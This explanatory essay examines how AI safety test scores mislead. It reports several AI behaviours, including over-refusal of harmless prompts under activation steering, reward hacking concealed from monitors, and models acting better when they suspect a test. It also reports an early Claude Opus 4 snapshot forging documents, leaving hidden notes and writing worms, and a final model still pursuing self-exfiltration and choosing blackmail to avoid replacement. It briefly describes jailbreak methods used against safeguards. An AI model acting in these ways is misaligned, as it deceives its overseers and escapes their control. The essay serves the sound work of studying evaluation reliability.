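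They tested four versions of activation steering, a technique that changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. The table shows results for two of the models they used, Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Any response other than a refusal counts as an answer.

| Steering method | Gemma, harmful refused | Gemma, harmless answered | Llama, harmful refused | Llama, harmless answered |
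|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | 31.2% | 97.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | 87.7% | 73.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 65.3% |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | 88.4% | 47.8% |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 70.8% |

On Llama, three methods are within a point of one another in refusing harmful prompts, but one of them answers 74% of the harmless ones and another only 48%. On Gemma, AST and AdaSteer look equally safe on harmful prompts, but AST refuses most of the harmless ones. Scores on a standard general-knowledge exam didn't reliably reflect the damage either. With CAST, Llama lost 0.07 points on the exam, while the share of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones it answered fell by 26.3 points. The variants stay very close to the original prompts, so Canesse and colleagues measured carry-over only to very similar prompts.

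Some of the automated agents' methods also made models refuse too many harmless requests, and Chen and colleagues rejected those methods. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One method left the model answering only 6% of harmless prompts, when the required minimum was 58%. An evaluator who counted only refusals of harmful requests would have ranked the rejected methods above the accepted ones.

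### Fixes that hide a failure

Some fixes reduce the number of failures a developer detects without reducing how often the model fails. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) explains how training could cause this. Suppose a model sometimes cheats, for example by making a program pass its checks without solving the problem. A monitor catches some of the cheating, and the developer withholds the reward in those cases. Cheating that the monitor misses still earns the full reward, so training reinforces it. Over time, the model may cheat as often as before but in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

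Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, compares hidden cheating to tumour cells that survive because the immune system fails to recognise them. In Hochberg's mathematical model, hidden cheating spreads when hiding lowers the reward by less than the penalty would, and honest work earns less reward than hidden cheating. This is most likely on tasks that the AI model has low confidence of solving. When its confidence is high, the same penalty can restore honest work.

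A developer can respond to cheating in two other ways that don't necessarily encourage the model to hide it. It can fix the flaw that allowed cheating to be rewarded, so that hidden cheating isn't rewarded either. It can also reward the model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, and check some of those reports. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, to avoid teaching models to hide.

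The evidence that penalties cause concealment is mixed. Hochberg cites an experiment in which a reasoning model, penalised whenever a second model caught it cheating, kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. Hochberg has not tested the mathematical model on the training of language models. But a reanalysis of 266 published training runs found that programs that passed the visible check and failed hidden ones were less common in runs with heavier penalties.

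If an evaluator grades answers with the same kind of monitor that the developer trained against, a failure hidden from that monitor will raise the pass rate just as a real repair would. Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with an independent one that is better at spotting concealed cheating. If both are properly calibrated and the independent monitor flags clearly more cases, the model is probably still cheating in ways the training monitor misses. An external evaluator's grader could serve as the independent monitor, as long as the developer has not trained the model against it.

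### Fixes that make a model suspect a test

A fix can also teach a model to behave well mainly when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a possible case. In about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, the model refused or commented because it suspected a test or a trick. Anthropic could not fully explain this but expected a link to safety training that now covered "behaviors broadly similar to some of those tested here."

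Outside evaluators also found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more often than earlier models. In scenarios from Britain's AI Security Institute, it said unprompted that it was in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. When the institute directly asked it to tell tests from real use, it was no better than earlier models. The training may have made the model think about tests more often without making it better at recognising them. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. It could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

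Anthropic gave reasons for still believing that the model was generally very safe. On most of the behaviours studied, it saw no significant disagreement between results from late training, formal evaluation and pilot use inside and outside the company. Most of the scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion would also have seemed odd to a human reader. Many less obvious scenarios, covering nearly all the risks Anthropic was worried about, never prompted such comments.

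The internal pilot is the most relevant of these reasons because it comes closest to showing how often the model fails in use. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because much of it was ordinary software engineering, where a model seldom has an opportunity to blackmail anyone.

Anthropic also investigated how much of the good behaviour depended on the model's awareness of being tested. Its researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with tests, fiction or fakery and suppressed them one at a time. On 100 honeypot prompts, the unaltered model never misbehaved and mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. With a pattern suppressed, the misbehaviour rate was usually between 0 and 5%, and at most 8–9%. Suppressing random patterns of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model did not by itself explain the effect.

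Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts, so in the worst case suppression erased most of the newer model's improvement on this test. With only 100 prompts, the remaining difference could be chance. On a set of research-sabotage scenarios, suppression raised the newer model's rate from zero to only a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On financial-crime scenarios, the newer model's rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for some of the improvement on certain tests but not all of it.

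The improvement was most fragile on the honeypot prompts, which came from nearly the same distribution as scenarios used in training. One would expect this pattern if the fix had taught the model to recognise that type of scenario, but the sabotage tests also resemble the training data, and the improvement on them mostly survived.

Pan was harsher in a post on the Alignment Forum, a research website, blaming training on alignment tests for the problem and arguing that awareness meaningfully improved how the model appeared to behave. The output of Haiku 4.5, the other model trained on honeypot-like scenarios, also expressed suspicion in all three families of extreme scenarios that Anthropic tried. Anthropic withheld the full results because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind, according to a passage of its system card quoted by Willison.

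Some newer models voice more awareness of being tested than their predecessors did, though not all do, so test-like training may not be the only cause. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes an increase over the models just before Opus 4.8, though results from Petri suggested a decrease.

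The problem also affects OpenAI's models. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, training o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules reduced scheming about 30-fold. The models' awareness of their situation also rose during the training, so it is hard to know how much of the reduction would hold outside tests.

Evaluation awareness complicates every measurement of carry-over from one test to another. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will also do well on a hidden benchmark or audit that looks artificial. A researcher would then measure a high g between tests even if the fix did nothing for users. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their work on larger models by rejecting methods that increased awareness, but a check based on a model's output can miss awareness that doesn't appear there.

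### What separates broad fixes from narrow ones

Carry-over depends partly on which other failures one counts. A filter trained on one example of a jailbreak may stop almost every variation of it but do nothing against an unrelated trick. In the experiments above, carry-over was high for rewordings and close variants, and near zero between some benchmarks that supposedly measured the same failure. A developer can therefore report high carry-over by testing its fix only on close variants of the original problem.

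Fixes seem to carry over to more untargeted failures when the developer uses varied material. A model can improve on a single benchmark by responding to its format or recurring phrases. Benchmarks written by different people share fewer of these features, so a method that improves scores on all of them is more likely to have changed the behaviour itself. Even superficial variety can help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to ordinary chat training, and the model improved faster on honeypots even though it never needed the tools.

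Explaining the reasons for good behaviour also helped, probably because the same reasons apply in situations the training data doesn't include. The quality of the explanations mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Two developers could therefore both truthfully say they had trained on principles, even if one's fix carried over to untargeted failures much better than the other's.

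Blocking one jailbreak is enough if the model has no deeper weakness, but if the jailbreak is a symptom of one, the fix leaves the cause in place. Developers can't always tell which is the case before making the fix. Anthropic's researchers at first had several explanations for the blackmail and settled on gaps in safety training only after a series of experiments.

An evaluator also can't tell from a description of a fix how far it will carry over to other failures. Chen and colleagues found that carry-over varied with the benchmark the agents had tuned on, in ways that were hard to foresee. The most reliable estimate of g comes from failures that the developer didn't use to train the model or to choose between candidate fixes, in situations that the model doesn't identify as tests.

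## Which version of the model is tested

A pass rate applies to one version of a model, but a developer makes many versions before a release, including snapshots from a single training run and variants trained with different data or settings. The developer can raise its published score without fixing anything by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best result. It can also release a different version from the one outsiders tested, so the published score may describe a model nobody uses.

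### How luck raises the best score

Every measured score depends partly on luck, and the best of several scores usually reflects more good luck than the others. Suppose developer B has ten versions of its model, each of which fails 12% of the time. B tests each version privately on a different set of 500 items and publishes only the lowest failure rate. Each result has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the ten results scatter around 12%, and the lowest is on average 9.8%.

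If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of n scores is too good, on average, by this many standard errors:

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n − 1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. The integral is about 1.5 for 10 versions and about 2 for 27.

| Versions tested | Average luck, in standard errors | B's published failure rate, 500 items | B's published failure rate, 5,000 items |
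|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.7% | 11.0% |

With 27 versions and 500 items, B would on average look safer than a rival that really fails 10% of the time and tests only once.

Unlike the bias from a narrow fix, this bias shrinks as the test gets larger. An evaluator can also remove it by testing the chosen version again on new items, because the luck doesn't carry over to them.

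### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The clearest public evidence of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks models by popularity rather than safety. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each model i has a strength πi and beats model j with probability πi/(πi + πj).

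*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased models at once under anonymous labels and then publish a score only for the one they released. To count these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google and none to academic labs. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images. The attributions are approximate, since a model may name the wrong developer. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

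Singh and colleagues then simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score a developer would find. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants where they describe the simulation. In a second simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could choose among several variants while the rival submitted only one.

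Arena disputed the 100-point figure in a reply to the paper and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests, and an 11-point lead less than 52%. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. The paper now describes simulated contests scored with the Bradley-Terry model, so the researchers seem to have revised the method. Arena's 11-point figure fits the arithmetic above if the standard error is about 5 points, because the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high.

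#### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

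Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this noise. Each interval extended about 20 points in either direction. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average through chance alone. At the same precision, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. The 38-point gap between the two larger models probably also reflects some real difference, since their intervals overlapped only slightly.

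#### When the chosen version really is better

Arena's operators argue that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. They also argue that Singh and colleagues' original simulation confused real differences between variants with measurement error. This distinction affects how much of a winner's lead disappears on retesting. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 2.8 standard errors above the family's average, and on average half of that lead will be real.

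A version can have a real lead on a test because it suits that test's particular prompts or graders, and that lead may be of little value elsewhere. Choosing that version then has much the same effect as a fix that carries over little to other settings. New votes or new items of the same kind could not expose this problem, because the version would lead on those too.

Private testing also shows developers what the test contains. Cohere more than tripled the number of prompts it collected by submitting three variants instead of one. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture without Arena data and on one that was 70% Arena data. The Arena data raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general-knowledge exam slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the result doesn't show how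 much a model would gain on the live site, because ArenaHard is scored by an AI judge, not human voters.

#### Versions that resemble one another

The figures of 1.5 and 2 standard errors assume that the random errors in the versions' scores are independent. If all versions answer the same items, an easy set raises all their scores, so picking the best score inflates the result less. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the average inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

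The correlation can be hard to determine even with full access to the versions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained five versions of a small model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Across all the questions, a typical pair of versions had a correlation of about 0.9. But the ranking they studied gives the two subjects equal weight. The smaller mathematics test contributed 91% of the random variation in the average score, and the versions' results on it were much less correlated, so the correlation of the ranked scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen also allowed for chance in which general-knowledge topics the exam covered, not just which questions.

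With a correlation of 0.46, the best of 27 versions scores about 1.5 standard errors too high instead of 2, and with a correlation of 0.92, about 0.6. In Yang and Chen's main scenarios, 27 correlated versions require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outside readers know neither the correlation nor the number of versions, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand.

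They also applied this method to 394 pairs of models from different developers ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no developer had picked the best of several versions. The top model did have a convincing lead, but under their main assumptions it would stop being convincing if the developer had picked the best of 27 versions. Readers of a crowded ranking should therefore distrust small leads whether or not they suspect private testing.

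The method applies only if the developer chose its set of versions before seeing any scores. A developer that tests a version, studies its failures and trains another is making pre-test fixes, which a correction for luck doesn't cover.

#### What Arena changed

Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, so the developer can't simply report its highest score. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this missed the main point, because a developer can use the scores to choose which model to release.

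Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. Arena instead promised to label some scores as provisional. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has marked a score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and it removes the label once enough new votes arrive. If Arena pools the new votes with the old ones, they reduce the bias only gradually. After 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 new ones, for instance, about 60% of the original bias would remain in the score.

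Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants, with no numerical limit. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but Arena will not stop testing a public model once testing has begun. In October 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task. If developers can choose among privately tested versions for this index too, the same bias could affect its safety comparisons.

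### Releasing a different version

Llama 4 also shows that a ranking can describe a model the public did not receive. Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena, where it placed second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed this was the released version, then noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Arena.

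Arena said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version to the leaderboard. Arena's current policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, but only if they offer a model on Arena before its general release.

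#### Claude Opus 4

Testing the wrong version can also make a developer look worse than it is. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo judged that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic against deploying it "either internally or externally".

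In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic attributed the findings largely, but not entirely, to a weakness it had not yet fixed. The snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the instructions a business or developer gives a model before a conversation begins. An early snapshot had searched for weapons-grade nuclear material when a system prompt told it to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so they would often have exposed this weakness.

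While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only dataset for this stage of training that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but it did not think the omission was the only cause, so it also made several other changes to the training. It never obtained results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but it believed, mainly based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use.

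If the fixes worked, Apollo's findings understate the safety of the model Anthropic released. There is good evidence that the fixes worked on the failures they targeted. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a system prompt told the model to sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots of the model complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as previous Claude models. Apollo's tests lack this before-and-after comparison.

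The evidence is weaker for other failures. The final model still usually continued an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed an earlier copy of itself had started it. Anthropic considered this a related form of excessive obedience and had added training against it only very late. In a version of the blackmail scenario that left the model no ethical way to avoid replacement, the final model still chose blackmail 84% of the time. The fixes may therefore have removed much, but not all, of what Apollo saw, and only rerunning Apollo's tests could show how much.

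An early test can be more accurate than a later one, as the invented example of developer A shows. A test before A's narrow fix would overestimate the released model's failure rate in use by 3.6 points, while a test after the fix would underestimate it by 11.2 points. But if the fix carried over fully, the early test would overestimate the rate by 18 points and the later test would be exactly right.

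Testers can also keep using an early version's results for comparison after the final version is released. When Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it compared the model's behaviour favourably with that of an early snapshot of Opus 4. A reader could easily take this as an improvement over the released Opus 4, but part of the difference may come from fixes Anthropic made to Opus 4 before its release.

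#### Checking that the versions match

Anthropic did more to connect the outside tests with the released model when it launched Sonnet 4.5. It gave Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute snapshots from late in development, although both called theirs an early snapshot. Anthropic wrote in the model's card that its own assessments had found no significant differences between those snapshots and the released version on the behaviours that it or the outside testers had studied, so it expected the outside findings to be reasonably representative.

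This is better evidence than Anthropic had for Opus 4, but it still depends on the developer's own tests. If those tests missed a difference, the outside results would not reveal it. An outside evaluator could check for one by repeating at least some of its test items on the final model. It could do this after release without special access, but the results would come too late to affect the release decision.

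### Two rules for reporting snapshots

For the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. These included some snapshots without safeguards, and Anthropic compiled the scores from all of them into its final assessment. It tested safeguards only on final or near-final snapshots.

Both rules make sense for deciding whether to release the model. Different snapshots were strongest in different fields, so a developer that tested only one could miss a dangerous ability. The highest score also partly reflects luck, as on Arena, but here luck makes the model look more dangerous, so the developer protects it more heavily. If Anthropic had taken the best safeguard result from any snapshot, luck would have made the model look safer than it was.

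The rule for capabilities is less suitable for comparing developers. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one tests ten snapshots while the other tests two. On average, the first will report a score about one standard error higher, so it will appear to have the more dangerous model only because it tested more thoroughly. The rule for safeguards avoids this problem, but "near-final" still allows a fix between the test and the release.

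Test results depend on the safeguards around a model as well as on the snapshot tested. In three tests of malicious coding requests, Opus 4 averaged 88% for safety without safeguards. With further safety training and the monitoring that Anthropic uses after release, it scored close to 100%. That increase is far larger than the two-point gap between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 90% without safeguards. A ranking that used one developer's score without safeguards and another's score with them would mostly reflect the difference in test conditions.

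## Unequal advance knowledge of the tests

Some developers know far more about a test than others, even when evaluators test the released version of every model under identical conditions. One developer may have written the test or spent months fixing weaknesses that the same evaluator found, while another may learn of the test only when the results come out.

Such differences can make equally safe models look unequal. In the earlier example, developer A knew far more about its model's failures on the test than about its failures in use, and the repaired model failed 5.2% of the time on the test but 16.4% in use. Suppose developer D starts with an identical model and makes an equally effective fix, but has never dealt with the evaluator and knows only 10% of its model's failures in either place. D's model then fails 16.4% of the time both on the test and in use, so it is as safe for users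 as A's but fails the test about three times as often.

### Evaluators who help with repairs

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart do more than grade models. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the British institute works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the developers strengthen their systems. The American body, now CAISSI, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it did the work described here.

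OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months of this kind of testing. In May 2025, the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change its products, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain the classifiers that screen conversations.

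The testers had access to prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policies on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This let them find failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to discover. OpenAI also saw in detail how the institute attacks a model.

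By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker along the way. Users clearly benefited, but OpenAI used the same set of the institute's jailbreaks to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. This measures how well a fix removes known failures (r) but not how far it carries over to others (g).

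CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how quickly a developer can make a fix. CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought the flaws could not be exploited, but then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This would count as a pre-test fix in any later test that used the same attack, although OpenAI made it after CAISI had tested the released product.

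Anthropic had similar arrangements with both governments. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two organizations tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company also gave them a list of known vulnerabilities and showed them the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could see how close each attack came to succeeding.

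The testers found that a false note saying a human had reviewed the content could get harmful material past the filters, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations in a form the filters missed. Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example. The redesign should stop a wider range of new attacks than the patch, but an evaluator who repeated only the two original attacks would give both fixes a perfect score.

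### A 40-fold increase in effort

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the older model. The newer model required a new jailbreak, which took an expert more than seven hours to develop, or about 40 times as long. The attacks extracted answers to requests about biological misuse 98% of the time on the older model and 89% of the time on the newer one.

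The institute credits this progress to new safety training, real-time monitoring and greater effort to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. It doesn't say how much of the increase came from each, or whether it had helped repair either model.

The share of the increase due to repairs depends on how long an expert would have needed to break the older model if its developer had already blocked the public jailbreak. If the answer is one hour, the repair accounts for a sixfold increase and everything else for a further sevenfold increase. If it is seven hours, the repair accounts for the whole increase, and if it is 11 minutes, the repair accounts for almost none of it. Blocking that jailbreak on the older model and timing an expert again would answer the question, but the institute's published figures don't include such a test.

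Repairs made together with the tester could also exaggerate the increase. Once a developer has blocked an expert's favourite methods, that expert needs longer to break the model, while an attacker with different methods may not. But testers who can see the classifiers' scores or know how the safeguards work should need less time than an equally skilled outsider, which biases the results in the other direction. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

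Even if the 40-fold figure is sound, it applies only to biological misuse. In another of the institute's comparisons, experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only ten minutes to find one for a different category on the same model. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the difference between the two models released six months apart. One reason is that developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitors, for a single category of request. A developer that leads on biological misuse may therefore have no lead on fraud or hacking.

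The institute also compared two recent models from different developers, again on biological misuse. An expert needed 30 minutes to jailbreak one and more than ten times as long to jailbreak the other. The institute usually attributes such gaps to how much effort and money a company has put into its defences and which models it chooses to protect best. More capable models are not noticeably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

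If safeguards depend mostly on effort, a developer that has worked hard on them deserves a better score. But part of that effort may have gone into fixing weaknesses the institute had found. Those fixes would slow the institute's next attack more than they would slow someone else's. The institute warns readers not to use its report to compare specific models or developers. It also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

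### Models tested only after release

Governments usually test Chinese models only after their public release. In September 2025, CAISI, then part of the standards agency NIST, reported on a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

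CAISI had by then spent about a year helping American developers with security, according to NIST, and had worked with both companies whose models it used for comparison. There is no sign that DeepSeek had similar help. CAISI was therefore evaluating DeepSeek while helping its American competitors, and NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

Even so, unequal help from CAISI probably explains little of the jailbreak result. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI used public jailbreak prompts. DeepSeek could have found these and trained its models to resist them without government help.

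The gap is also too large for narrow fixes to have easily reversed the ranking. Suppose DeepSeek made no fix, so that 94% was its original failure rate. On the assumptions of the earlier arithmetic, an American model could fail more often in use only if its original failure rate was between 94% and 100% and its fixes removed less than 6% of its failures in use. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of the gap is not. If the American developers blocked the public jailbreaks and little else, DeepSeek's models could be almost as safe as theirs against new jailbreaks.

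#### Known attacks and new ones

CAISI partly addressed this problem when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that testers first tried to hijack agents with 31 publicly available attacks, choosing the most effective one for each model and situation. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. It needed fewer attempts to break GLM-5.2 than to break the closed American models, but more than to break other open models.

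A perfect score on public attacks and a weaker one on new attacks are consistent with Z.ai having trained against the public ones, but they do not prove it, because an attack tailored to a model should work better than a general one whatever the developer has done. The search for new attacks also covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, with five runs per model. It still gave a more useful comparison than the public attacks, because a developer cannot prepare for attacks that do not yet exist. CAISI had earlier drawn the same lesson from its hijacking experiments, advising evaluators to keep adapting their attacks as new systems become resistant to known ones.

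GLM-5.2's refusals also depended heavily on how testers presented the task. It refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws.

GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models on sensitive biological questions. For these safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on, as they are for ordinary customers. It ran the Chinese models without added filters, as they would run for someone who downloads them. This is a fair comparison of what users encounter, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference comes from the models' own training.

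#### Tests of what a model can do

Much of CAISI's work on Chinese models measures capability, where pre-test fixes don't cause the same bias. CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests so that filters would not hide what the models could do. A fix that works through such a filter therefore can't affect the score, though trained refusals remained active and could still lower it.

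Capability scores have a different problem, because developers want them to be high. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a well-known public coding benchmark and by 19 on PortBench. Familiarity with the public benchmark could have narrowed the gap there, but the two tests also require different skills.

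*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American institutes, is also mostly about capability. The institutes published it a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Whether Moonshot knew about the institutes' safeguard tests in advance does not affect that difference.

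The report's only finding about safeguards is that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to write exploits or attack the network. The institutes had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so this finding can't show that Kimi K3 is less safe than those models.

### China's own pre-release test

The test that Chinese developers prepare for before release is their own government's. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for public AI services that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers are to assemble at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors sample 1,000 or more of these, the model must answer at least 90% of the sample acceptably. Much of the standard concerns political content.

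Officials then put their own questions to the model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company failed its first attempt, received no clear explanation, asked other companies what to change and passed on its second attempt. The changes it made between attempts were clearly pre-test fixes. Developers with well-informed contacts presumably have to guess less about what to change, but the result is only a pass or a failure, so there is no ranking for their fixes to distort.

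Preparing for this test may not help a model on a foreign one, and could even lower its score there. In the 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Some of the answers CAISI marked as failures may be ones a Chinese developer's model has to give to pass the Chinese test.

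### Access to new models in 2026

Politics now partly determines which developers can repair weaknesses with a government's help. In July 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That access broke down two months later.

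Anthropic first released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting the institute test it. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that later testing can still find problems, but that the institute had lost the chance to test the model while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. The White House had asked both companies not to share these with the British testers until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

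The American government withdrew its request in October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan said he was very confident that Britain could test the latest models but, when asked whether the arrangement would last, said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, The Next Web, 2026). The institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models, Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in November (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

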